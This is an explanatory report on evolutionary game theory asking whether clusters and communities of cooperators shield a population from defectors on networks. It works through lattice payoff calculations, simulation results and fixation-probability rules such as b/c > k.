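# Do communities of cooperators protect a population against defectors on networks?

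## The claim, the game and the meaning of protection

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when those with higher payoffs are imitated more or leave more offspring. One of its oldest problems is cooperation. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit others, while a defector accepts such benefits and gives up nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors earn more and cooperators die out. Few real populations mix this evenly. Bacteria mostly affect the cells beside them, and people deal mostly with people they know. In such populations, cooperators can end up linked mainly to one another.

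This report examines the claim that a community of cooperators keeps defectors from taking over, and does so better if it forms before they arrive. "Cooperative community effect" describes this claim but is not an established technical term. The literature mostly uses "spatial reciprocity" or "network reciprocity" for the underlying idea. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) used "spatial reciprocity" for games on regular grids, where cooperators can coexist with defectors and sometimes outcompete them, and "network reciprocity" for the same effect on networks of any shape. The word "reciprocity" is slightly misleading because nobody in the basic models returns or remembers a favour. A cooperator helps every neighbour, including defectors, and any protection it has comes from its position in the network.

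### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a story in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession.

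Here, silence is cooperation and confession is defection. In general, a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, where T (the temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) is for mutual cooperation, P is for mutual defection, and S is for cooperating with a defector. In the simplest case, the donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give its partner b, with b greater than c, and a defector gives nothing.

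| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | b − c | −c |
| A defector earns | b | 0 |

Switching from cooperation to defection saves exactly c, whoever the partner is.

Many simulations use a different version with one adjustable number, T. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets T, and all other payoffs are 0. An exploited cooperator therefore gets the same payoff as a defector who meets another defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a weak Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection is never worse than cooperation but is not always better. This version is slightly more favorable to cooperators than the donation game, where an exploited cooperator loses c, so thresholds from the two versions are not interchangeable.

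### What happens without a network

Suppose everyone in a well-mixed population of N agents, of whom i cooperate, plays the donation game with everyone else. A cooperator has i − 1 cooperating partners among the other N − 1 agents and incurs a cost c each time, so it averages b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c per game. A defector has i cooperating partners and incurs no cost, so it averages bi/(N − 1). The defector therefore averages c + b/(N − 1) more, however many agents cooperate. The c is the cost it avoids. The small extra term, b/(N − 1), arises because a cooperator cannot donate to itself and so has one fewer donor than a defector.

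With b = 5, c = 1 and N = 101, the lead is 1.05:

| Cooperators among 101 agents | A cooperator averages | A defector averages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| 51 | 1.50 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

Each player earns 4 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects, but in any mixed population defectors earn more than cooperators. If the higher-earning strategy spreads, the average payoff falls from 4 to 0.

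Assortment, the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than by chance, could reverse the defectors' lead. Nowak gives a simple way to compute its effect, originally for games among relatives. Suppose every agent plays a fraction r of its games with its own kind and the rest with random members of a large population, a share x of whom cooperate. A cooperator then averages r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c), and a defector averages (1 − r)bx. The difference is rb − c, which doesn't depend on x. Cooperators therefore lead when b/c exceeds 1/r, which for b = 5 and c = 1 means that r must exceed 0.2. At r = 0.5 they lead by 1.5 per game, but at r = 0.1 they trail by 0.5, so some assortment is not necessarily enough.

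According to *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, this tendency of cooperators to interact with each other is common to the proposed mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation, including kinship and group selection. A network is one way to produce it. But the calculation treats r as constant and the same for everybody, while on a network r varies between individuals and over time. A cooperator deep inside a group of cooperators meets no defectors, while one at the edge may meet several, and these proportions change as strategies spread.

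### Networks, clusters and communities

On a network, each agent occupies a node and plays only with its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. The number of neighbours is its degree, k. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a large population behaves as well mixed when every pair of agents shares a link, and also when each agent plays only a few partners, newly drawn at random each round. Cooperators can therefore benefit from being linked to each other only if those links persist across rounds.

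A cluster is a connected set of agents using the same strategy, so it can change from one round to the next without any link moving. A community is a set of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network, whatever strategies its members use, and it can consist entirely of defectors. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) uses this distinction. It models nearly isolated communities, some of them containing both cooperators and defectors, and finds that cooperation succeeds when the benefits cooperators share within their communities outweigh what defectors collect in the mixed ones.

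The clustering coefficient is the share of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. It doesn't measure clusters of cooperators or communities. If agents sit on a ring and each is linked to the two nearest on either side, every agent has four neighbours and so six pairs of neighbours. Three of those pairs are linked, so the coefficient is one half. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours (up, down, left and right), no two neighbours of the same agent are linked, so there are no triangles and the coefficient is zero. A solid block of cooperators on that grid is still a cluster. So we can't infer that a network has triangles from finding that cooperators cluster on it, or infer that it has communities from finding triangles. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, treated average degree, variation in degree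 and clustering coefficient as separate properties in their simulations.

Besides payoffs, a model needs an update rule, which determines how agents change strategy or are replaced. Under unconditional imitation, each agent copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete by payoff to fill its place. Under the best-response rule in Szabó and Fáth's catalogue, each agent picks the strategy that would earn it the most against its neighbours' current strategies. In the donation game that strategy is always defection, so no arrangement of links can sustain cooperation among agents who update this way. Cooperators in the basic models survive because agents copy successful neighbours, so an agent with prosperous cooperating neighbours may copy them even though it would earn more by defecting.

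Even small differences between rules matter. Birth-death updating reverses the order of death-birth updating. An agent first reproduces, with a chance that depends on its payoff, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, studied networks where all agents have the same degree and payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. Death-birth updating can favour cooperation on these networks, but they proved that birth-death updating never does, however the cooperators are arranged.

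### Four things protection can mean

*The effect of asymmetric reproductive ability on the evolution of cooperation* has a typical one-line version of the claim, that cooperators survive by forming "compact clusters to resist the invasion of defectors". Invasion is the spread of an initially rare strategy through a population that uses another. But "resist" could mean at least four things:

- A lone defector fails to spread among cooperators.
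- A cluster of cooperators with defectors all around it survives.
- That cluster grows.
- A cooperating community stays cooperative after defectors are planted in it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, and it is easy to find models in which they come apart.

One standard measure of protection against a lone defector is the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy starting from one agent takes over the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, this would be 1/N, or about 1% among 101 agents. Selection opposes a defector's takeover when its chance is lower than that. Nowak defines a separate fixation probability for a lone cooperator among defectors because the two starting points pose different problems. Under some update rules, though, a single condition on b/c and k answers both. A defector that fails to take over may still survive. *Approximate master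 equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) analyses a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents pay into a common pot and the group shares the enlarged total. A defector with only cooperators around it earns the most it can, but two defectors side by side earn less than the cooperators next to them. Clusters of defectors therefore alternate between one agent and two, persisting for a long time without spreading.

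A cluster of cooperators can survive even when cooperation almost disappears from the population. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, simulated 10,000 agents on a grid with eight neighbours each, under unconditional imitation, following the lattice model that Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced in 1992. On average, half the agents began as cooperators. With the temptation at 1.67, rectangular blocks of cooperators at least three agents wide and three long could survive indefinitely. Yet the average share of cooperators at the end was about 0.02%, or two agents in 10,000. Since the smallest durable block contains nine agents, most runs must have ended with no cooperators at all.

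The growth of cooperation does not guarantee that it will later resist defectors. *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* separates the question of how cooperation spreads where only defectors existed from the question of what stops cheats from spreading once everyone cooperates. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (2025) gives an example, a model in which agents on a lattice can cooperate, defect or choose an "individual solution". Cooperators sometimes took over the entire lattice. But when random mutation then kept introducing other strategies, at a rate of one in 10,000, defectors spread into the clusters of cooperators and cooperation broke down. The individual solution, rather than defection, came to dominate the lattice.

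Imitation can hide this sort of weakness. An agent can only copy a strategy that somebody is using, so a population that changes by imitation alone stays cooperative for ever once the last defector has gone. This stability is no evidence that the population could withstand a new defector. To test that, researchers have to introduce one.

A planted defector starts inside the community, perhaps with cooperators on every side, whereas defectors who surround a cluster can reach only its edge. The test design must specify whether the planted defector can change strategy. If it can, its neighbours may convert it, and full cooperation may return. Otherwise full cooperation is impossible, and the test should measure how many of the others start to defect.

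Many outcomes are possible between complete recovery and collapse. In one simulation in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), large clusters of cooperators expanded at the defectors' expense, and later a few defectors appeared inside some of them and lived off their neighbours' contributions. In another of its simulations, the clusters stayed small, had no interior cooperators with high payoffs to support those at the edges, and disappeared by step 1,000. *The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) rightly argues that cooperators' survival involves much more than forming clusters.

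### Two comparisons

Showing that clustering protects cooperators requires comparing clustered and well-mixed populations with the same payoffs, update rule and initial number of cooperators, because a cluster's survival among defectors is not enough evidence on its own. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, made this comparison systematically and found that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma over a "small but important parameter range".

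Comparing two networks can narrow down the cause. Segovia-Martin compared the grid with a random network in which every agent also had eight neighbours but short loops were rare. On the random network, cooperators had fallen to about 19% by a temptation of 1.45. On the grid, cooperation remained high up to about 1.55, and cooperators still made up 43% at 1.60. Degree cannot explain the gap, because it was the same in both networks. But neither population was well mixed, so the gap shows how much one pattern of links helps cooperators compared with another, not how much having a network helps them.

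Testing the part of the claim about timing requires comparing cooperators who cluster before defectors arrive with cooperators who face them from the start. Most simulations don't allow this comparison because they place both strategies at random and let them compete immediately. In *Sustaining Cooperation on Networks*, Raghunandan and Subramanian instead began with a population of cooperators and switched some of them to defection. This tests whether established cooperation can withstand defectors. Showing that being established helped would also require runs with the same number of defectors present from the start.

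The obvious confounder is the number of cooperators. Cooperators who have had time to cluster may also have had time to multiply, so a defector who arrives late may fail simply because it meets more of them. A fair test gives both groups the same number of cooperators and defectors at the moment they meet and varies only the arrangement, and it should also include a well-mixed control. In the example with 101 agents, a single defector who arrives after the 100 cooperators are established still out-earns them by 1.05 per game, the same margin as if it had arrived at the start.

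## What the payoffs at the edge of a cluster decide

Unlike in a well-mixed population, a defector's payoff advantage on a grid depends on its position. We can work out the consequences by hand in Nowak and May's 1992 model. Each agent occupies one square and, in every round, plays the game with temptation T against its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares, then adds up its payoffs. A cooperator earns 1 for each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns T for each. All agents then update at once by unconditional imitation.

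This update rule does not protect cooperators by itself. If every agent neighboured every other, all cooperators would copy a lone defector, and cooperation would vanish in one round at any T above 1.

### A block of cooperators among defectors

Suppose nine cooperators form a 3×3 block with only defectors around them. The payoffs in the block and in the ring just outside it are as follows, with cooperators in bold:

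| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| 3T | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

The best-placed defectors touch three cooperators and earn 3T. Each also touches a cooperator who earns 5. If T is below 5/3, the defectors earn less than that cooperator, so they switch to cooperation and the block grows.

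When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block neither grows nor shrinks. Each cooperator copies its highest-earning neighbour, and all eight cooperators at the edge touch the centre, who earns 8. Defectors beside the block earn at most 3T, which is less than 8 in this range, so the edge cooperators keep cooperating. This holds even at the corners, where a cooperator earns 3 and a defector beside it earns at least 5. Above 8/3, all eight switch to defection together, and the centre follows one round later.

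The one agent who meets no defectors therefore protects the block. A 2×2 block has no such agent. Each member earns 3, and the best-placed defector outside earns 2T. Nowak (2006) shows in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that the block therefore grows when T is below 3/2 and disappears when T is above it. A lone cooperator earns nothing and always disappears.

### A defector among cooperators

A single defector on a grid otherwise full of cooperators earns 8T, its eight neighbours earn 7 each, and the cooperators beyond them earn 8. Since 8T is more than 8 for any temptation T above 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector.

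That success leaves the defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit. In the new 3×3 block of defectors, the centre earns 0, the middle of each side earns 3T, and each corner, which touches five cooperators, earns 5T. The cooperators just outside the block earn between 5 and 7, but each touches a cooperator further out who earns 8. If T is below 8/5, 5T is less than 8, so they copy that cooperator and the defectors stop spreading. If T is above 8/5, they copy the corner defectors, and the block grows to 5×5 and keeps expanding.

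When T is below 8/5, the cooperators confine the defector but never eliminate it. Nowak shows that the block of nine defectors stays as it is when T is between 7/5 and 8/5. When T is below 7/5, the block shrinks back to a single defector, which converts its eight neighbours, and the cycle repeats forever.

Confining a defector within a cluster also depends on having enough cooperators further out. If the centre of an isolated 3×3 block of cooperators defects, it earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so the other eight copy it and the block disappears in one round. Without that defection, the block could have survived indefinitely at any T below 8/3, even though it was surrounded by defectors.

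### When both kinds of block grow

When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, blocks of cooperators can grow among defectors and blocks of defectors can grow among cooperators. Which strategy advances depends on the shape of the border. At T = 1.65, a defector at the corner of a large square block of defectors earns 8.25, more than any cooperator can, so the defectors advance there. A defector in the middle of a side earns only 4.95, less than the 5 earned by the cooperators facing it, so it switches to cooperating. EvoLudo's online tutorial *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes* notes more generally that clusters of cooperators can expand along straight borders but are vulnerable along rugged ones and at corners. In Nowak's simulations in this range, clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and cooperators make up about 30% of the population from most starting arrangements.

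Nowak and May's own interval was 9/5 to 2, because in their main version each agent also played a game against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's. A block of cooperators then grows if 3T is less than 6, and cooperators confine a block of defectors if 5T is less than 9. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022) give the intervals for both versions in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*.

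Wu and colleagues also ran one of Nowak and May's examples until it began to repeat. It starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99×99 grid of cooperators, with T between 9/5 and 2. Nowak and May had estimated that cooperators would level off at about 32%, and runs of up to 2,000 rounds gave similar results. But a finite grid has finitely many arrangements, and under this rule each arrangement determines the next, so the population must eventually repeat itself or stop changing. Wu and colleagues proved this for nearly all payoffs, on any network. In this example, the population began repeating after about a billion rounds, with 96 cooperators left among 9,801 agents. These cooperators formed 16 clusters of six, each rotating forever among defectors.

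This shows that being established first does not always protect a community. The cooperators held the whole grid, and a single defector still caused them to lose 99% of it, although a few small clusters survived. The counterexample is slightly weaker on larger grids, where the population can take far longer to settle, so an observer would normally see the mixture of about 30%.

The thresholds also depend on the number of neighbours. If each agent has only four, a lone defector turns into a cross of five defectors. Each arm of the cross touches three cooperators and earns 3T, while the best-earning cooperators nearby earn 4. Cooperators therefore confine the defectors only when T is below 4/3, compared with 8/5 on the grid with eight neighbours. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein worked through the border payoffs for four neighbours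 and found five regimes, ranging from complete takeover by defectors to coexistence with cooperators in the majority.

### How often protective clusters form

These calculations begin with tidy blocks. Segovia-Martin began instead with a random, roughly half-and-half mix of strategies and ran the model 1,000 times at each T, for 100 rounds, on both the 10,000-agent grid and the random network of equal degree. The final shares of cooperators were:

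| T | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 94% | 92% |
| 1.20 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.40 | 82% | 21% |
| 1.50 | 90% | 7% |
| 1.55 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

On the grid, cooperation collapses in two steps, around 8/5 and at 5/3, as expected from the hand calculations. The results at T = 1.65 and 1.66 are identical because no comparison of payoffs changes between them. The 43% at T = 1.60 depends on how the program breaks ties, because that value lies exactly on the 8/5 threshold, where a cooperator can have a cooperating neighbour and a defecting neighbour who both earn 8. Even at low T some defectors survive, mostly in thin lines between blocks of cooperators.

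Cooperation starts to decline at a much lower T on the random network than on the grid, because the random network has too few short loops for cooperators to form solid blocks. When T is above 5/3, however, more cooperators survive on the random network, with an average of about 40 at T = 1.70 compared with two on the grid.

Most of those 40 belong to stars. In a complete star, a cooperator at the hub has eight cooperating neighbours, called leaves, and earns 8. Each leaf's only cooperating neighbour is the hub, so it earns 1. A defector attached to a leaf earns T. As long as T is less than 8, the leaves keep copying the hub and the star doesn't shrink. It doesn't grow either, because no defector outside copies a leaf that earns only 1. At T = 1.80, single stars made up 76% of the stable clusters on the random network, and pairs of linked hubs with 14 leaves made up another 14%. Like the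 stars, the solid rectangles that survive on the grid have at least one member whose neighbours all cooperate.

The number of stable clusters on the grid fell from 226 in 1,000 runs at T = 1.70 to 50 at 1.80 and 8 at 2.00 because fewer clusters formed. Finished clusters were no weaker at T = 2.00 than at 1.70, since a 3×3 block holds until T = 8/3 and a star until T = 8.

Segovia-Martin explains the earlier collapse on the grid in a similar way. When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, rectangular blocks of cooperators can still grow, but the irregular clusters from which most growth had started either stop expanding or break up. This is probably only part of the reason, because blocks of defectors can also grow once T exceeds 8/5. The last drop, from 21% to almost nothing, comes exactly where blocks of cooperators can no longer grow, although those that form stay intact.

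A random start almost never contains a finished block. A 3×3 block of cooperators inside a ring of 16 defectors requires 25 particular agents to have the right strategies, and the chance of this at any given place is about 1 in 34 million. With 10,000 possible places on the grid, we would expect about 0.3 of these blocks in 1,000 runs, far fewer than the 226 that survived at T = 1.70. Nearly all the survivors must have taken shape or become isolated after the start. The initial share of cooperators also matters. In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang (2015) found that a cluster spanning the whole system forms only if this share exceeds a threshold.

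### How a stray cooperator endangers a cluster

Other cooperators often stop a cluster from forming. Consider a 3×3 block of cooperators at T = 1.7. The best-placed defector outside touches three members of the block and earns 5.1, less than the centre's 8. If two stray cooperators also touch that defector, it earns 8.5, even though the strays last only one round. The three members beside it now have a neighbour who earns more than the centre, so they switch to defection. This leaves a 2×3 block whose best-earning members get 5, while the best-placed defectors around it get 5.1, so the remaining six switch in the next round.

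Unfinished stars are even easier to disrupt. A hub with three cooperating neighbours earns 3. If one of its defecting neighbours touches no other cooperator, that defector earns T and switches to cooperating, which brings the star closer to completion. But if the defector also touches one stray cooperator, it earns 2T. When T is above 1.5, this exceeds 3, so the defector keeps defecting and the hub copies it. Stray cooperators are almost everywhere when half the population, chosen at random, starts out cooperating.

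The donation game can test this explanation. On the grid with eight neighbours, a cooperator pays 8c in total. In a 3×3 block of cooperators, the centre therefore earns 8b − 8c and the middle of a side earns 5b − 8c, while the best-placed defector outside earns 3b. The block therefore grows if b/c is above 4 and holds as long as b/c is above 1.6. A lone defector again converts its eight neighbours, and the resulting block of defectors cannot grow further if 8b − 8c exceeds 5b, or equivalently if b/c is above 8/3. So when b/c is between 8/3 and 4, neither kind of block grows, whereas in Nowak and May's version both grow in the middle range.

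McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011), in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, simulated the donation game with 40,000 agents on this grid, using the same copying rule. They mainly studied agents who could recognise one another's inherited markers, but they also ran the game with only one marker, so that agents could not tell one another apart. In these one-marker runs, about 90% cooperated when b/c was above 4, which is consistent with the block calculation. Cooperation fell to zero when b/c was below 2, even though a block that had already formed would persist at b/c as low as 1.6.

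Strays could explain that gap. One stray raises the best-placed defector's payoff from 3b to 4b, which exceeds the centre's 8b − 8c exactly when b/c is below 2. Below that ratio, a single stray is enough to destroy a 3×3 block. The match is only suggestive, because other cluster shapes also matter, but it is consistent with Segovia-Martin's results, in which cooperation disappears from a random starting mix well before a finished, isolated cluster would fail as b/c falls.

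### When isolated defectors die out

Small clusters of defectors can be just as persistent. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* examines when clusters of one or two defectors disappear in its common-pot game. In the basic version, each agent forms a group with its k neighbours on a random network, each cooperator contributes 1, and the pot grows by a factor of r. At each step, a random agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's. Without noise, it copies that neighbour only if the neighbour earned more.

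With four neighbours and r = 6, for example, a lone defector earns 4.8 and each cooperator beside it earns 3.8, so sooner or later one of those cooperators copies it. The two defectors then earn 3.6 each, less than the 3.8 earned by the cooperators next to them, and one of the two, determined by chance, becomes a cooperator again. If the original defector switches, the remaining defector is one step away from the first one's position.

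Groups of one or two defectors wander across the network in this way, and when they meet they can merge and shrink again. The number of groups falls roughly in inverse proportion to time until only one remains. Without noise, that last group never disappears, but noise can eliminate isolated groups because it sometimes leads a lone defector to copy a cooperator who earned less.

In a second version, agents also take part in the groups centred on each of their neighbours. With four neighbours, even a lone defector earns less than the cooperators beside it when r exceeds 25/3 (about 8.3), so noise isn't needed for it to die out. When r is between 6.25 and 8.3, small groups wander and merge as before.

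These conditions are very favourable to cooperation. An agent with four neighbours gets back r/5 of each unit it contributes, so when r is above 5 it gains by contributing and there is no dilemma. Defectors can persist even then because agents copy whoever earned more instead of working out which strategy would earn them the most. When r is below 5, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff, but the network still helps cooperators survive. Without noise, they can coexist with defectors down to r = 2.5, whereas they die out in the corresponding well-mixed population.

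### What deterministic copying leaves out

Unconditional imitation assumes that all agents update at the same moment, compare payoffs perfectly and never make mistakes. Cooperators can sometimes spread without simultaneous updates. Nowak shows a 3×3 block of cooperators still spreading at T = 1.59 when agents update one at a time in random order. But randomness makes straight borders rough, which favours defectors.

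In the simulations, an isolated 3×3 block of cooperators at T = 1.7 lasts for ever, partly because strict copying rules out mistakes. One mistaken defection at its centre would destroy it, as would two mistaken acts of cooperation next to the same well-placed defector outside it.

Rare errors can also determine where a population spends most of its time. Szabó and Fáth give an example from another game, in which hunters earn 5 each if everyone hunts stag and 4 each if everyone hunts hare. Without errors, the group keeps whichever habit it has, but with very rare errors it spends almost all its time hunting hare, because it takes fewer mistakes to abandon stag than to abandon hare. In a large group, the change can take so long that nobody would see it. Similarly, in lattice models where copying is random but nobody tries a new strategy, a finite population generally ends up with only cooperators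 or only defectors, but Nowak notes that the two can coexist for longer than the lifetime of the universe.

Enough noise can remove the protection. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* also studies the donation game, with agents who compare themselves with one random neighbour at a time. When noise is so large that payoffs barely affect copying, cooperators die out whatever the value of b/c. The outcome also depends on the update rule, since death-birth updating can favour cooperators even when payoffs have very little influence.

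## Mathematical results on when defectors spread

Outcomes can be calculated by hand when the blocks are regular and copying follows a strict rule. When replacement is partly random, one newcomer can lead to an enormous number of arrangements, so mathematicians calculate its chance of eventually taking over. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no efficient method can calculate this chance for every network and every strength of selection, unless P = NP. Most exact results therefore assume weak selection, the limit in which payoffs only slightly alter the chance of being copied.

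### Why 1/N is the benchmark

When payoffs have no influence, agents still replace one another at random, and eventually everyone's strategy descends from a single member of the starting population. If all N members are equally likely to be that ancestor, each has a 1/N chance. Selection favours a newcomer if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

Under death-birth updating without selection, an agent's chance of passing its strategy to everyone is proportional to its degree, the number of neighbours it has. The hub of a star-shaped network therefore succeeds half the time. But the average over all starting positions is still 1/N, so the 1/N benchmark also applies to networks where degrees differ, if the newcomer appears at a random node.

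### The rule that b/c must exceed k

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that death-birth updating favours a lone cooperator and opposes a lone defector when b/c is greater than k. The reverse holds when b/c is less than k. Their derivation assumes weak selection, a population much larger than k and a network with few short loops.

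The rule is easiest to check on a ring where each agent has two neighbours. The descendants of a lone cooperator always form an unbroken row, which can only change at its ends. Consider a row of at least three cooperators:

- If the defector just beyond the row dies, the last cooperator competes for the gap with a defector on the far side. The cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and pays for two donations, so it earns b − 2c. The defector has no cooperating neighbours and earns 0.
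- If the last cooperator in the row dies, the next cooperator along competes with the defector just outside. The cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 2c, while the defector earns b.

In both cases the cooperator leads by b − 2c, so the row tends to grow when b/c is above 2.

With more neighbours, the cooperators' descendants break up into scattered groups, but the same comparison works on average. The agent that died gave the same amount to a cooperator and a defector beside the gap, so any difference in what they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. Because offspring settle beside their parents, cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that, under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, whatever share of the population cooperates.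 It therefore receives b more on average but gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so its average payoff minus the defector's is b − kc.

This condition has the same form as the earlier one for assortment, rb > c, with 1/k in place of r. Having fewer neighbours favours cooperation because each cooperator then gives more of its help to agents who are likely to be its relatives.

### Why the update rule matters

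Under birth-death updating, where reproduction comes before death, the border of the row of cooperators on the ring moves only when one of the two agents at the border replaces the other. The last cooperator still earns b − 2c, but it now competes with the defector beside it, which earns b. The defector therefore earns 2c more than the cooperator, however large b is.

The same thing happens with more neighbours. The cooperator still has one extra cooperating neighbour among the other k − 1, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which cancels this advantage. Both receive the same benefits on average, but only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. Under death-birth updating, the rivals are on opposite sides of a vacant site, so the cooperator usually isn't helping its own competitor.

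*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four update rules on networks where every agent's links have the same total weight. In general, these networks help cooperators only if payoffs affect the second step of an update, when the neighbours of one agent compete with each other. If a random agent reproduces and its neighbours then compete by payoff to avoid replacement, the condition for selection to favour cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating, even though birth comes first. If payoffs instead determine who dies and a random neighbour fills the gap, selection never favours cooperation.

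Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, call this sensitivity troubling because natural populations don't strictly alternate births and deaths. They propose a rule that mixes birth-death and death-birth updating. Pires and Broom, in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, write that this work shows pure birth-death updating to be an exceptional case among such mixtures.

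*Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) describes networks with strong and weak links on which even pure birth-death updating can favour cooperators. The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) that cooperators need approaches 1 as the difference between strong and weak links grows. So the result that birth-death updating rules out cooperation holds for networks where all agents are equally well connected, but not for networks in general.

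Ohtsuki and colleagues find that social imitation also changes the threshold: b/c must exceed k + 2 when a randomly chosen agent either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities that depend on payoffs. Defectors at a border earn more than the cooperators beside them, so they are more likely to keep their strategy.

### The exact rule for a finite population

The b/c > k rule is slightly too generous in small populations. In simulations with 100 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that exceeding k was necessary but not sufficient, and the rule fitted better with 500. Allen and colleagues give the exact threshold under weak selection for any connected network where all N agents have k neighbours:

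critical b/c = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2)

For k = 10, this gives 12.25 with 100 agents and 10.38 with 500. If k is exactly half of N, the denominator is zero and no b/c is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. If k is larger still, the formula gives a negative number. Selection again never favours cooperation, but it can favour spite, in which an agent lowers its own payoff to harm others.

Their formula for the fixation probability also shows how much difference this makes. Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and an agent's reproductive rate is 1 plus a thousandth of its average payoff per neighbour. With 100 agents, the results are:

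| Neighbours (k) | Critical b/c | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 1.0085% | 0.9915% |
| 10 | 12.25 | 0.9710% | 1.0290% |
| 50 | no finite value | 0.9510% | 1.0490% |
| 99 | −99 | 0.9485% | 1.0515% |

With 99 neighbours each, everyone is linked to everyone else and the population is well mixed. A lone defector then takes over about one time in 95, compared with one in 101 when k = 4. So selection can "oppose" defectors while barely reducing their chances. The gap is small partly because the calculation assumes weak selection. Stronger selection could widen it but would make the formula less reliable. Allen and colleagues simulated several kinds of network and found that their threshold was still accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's reproductive rate by 2.5%.

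In each row, the two chances add up to 2%, because whatever payoffs add to a lone cooperator's chance they subtract from a lone defector's. An agent that switches to cooperation pays c and gives each neighbour b. An agent that switches to defection saves c and withdraws b, which is the same change with the signs reversed. In the donation game, this holds whatever the neighbours do. A single condition therefore determines both whether cooperators can enter a population of defectors and whether they can keep defectors out. A network that passes the test gives established cooperators no separate advantage for having arrived first. (This compares lone newcomers only. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for other starting arrangements, which can have different thresholds.)

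The clustering coefficient doesn't appear in the formula. With 100 agents and four neighbours each, cooperators need a b/c above 4.26 on both the ring described earlier, which has a coefficient of one half, and a grid whose opposite edges join up, which has a coefficient of zero. The formula depends on links only through the chance that two random steps along them, starting from an agent, lead back to that agent. This chance is 1/k whether or not the agent's neighbours are linked to each other.

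This result is compatible with Segovia-Martin's simulations, where cooperation lasted up to a much higher temptation on the grid than on a random network of equal degree. Agents in those simulations always copied their best-earning neighbour, so a small lead in payoff could decide the outcome at once. Under weak selection, the same lead only shifts the odds. Loops can therefore help cooperators under one rule and make no difference to the threshold under another.

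### Why dense links alone don't protect cooperators

A fully linked group is a well-mixed population, so a member who switches to defection earns more than all the others, as in the calculation at the start. The others can all see its higher payoff, and the defector can exploit every cooperator they are linked to inside the group. Adding links inside a community therefore removes the sheltered positions that protected the 3×3 block.

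Whether a real animal network promotes cooperation can depend on how its links are weighted. Allen and colleagues analysed records of which individuals spent time together among Grevy's zebras and among wild asses. When they counted every observed association, the networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations. When they gave much more weight to the animals' preferred companions, the networks could promote cooperation. They calculated how cooperation might evolve on these networks and did not observe cooperative behaviour.

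### Networks of any shape

Allen and colleagues analysed uneven networks by tracing ancestry instead of counting neighbours. Under death-birth updating, each agent inherited its strategy from a neighbour, which inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Without selection, this line of ancestors is a random walk across the network. If two agents' lines have met since the newcomer appeared, both agents inherited their strategy from the same ancestor, so they must share it. The longer two walks take to meet, the longer the two agents can be expected to use different strategies.

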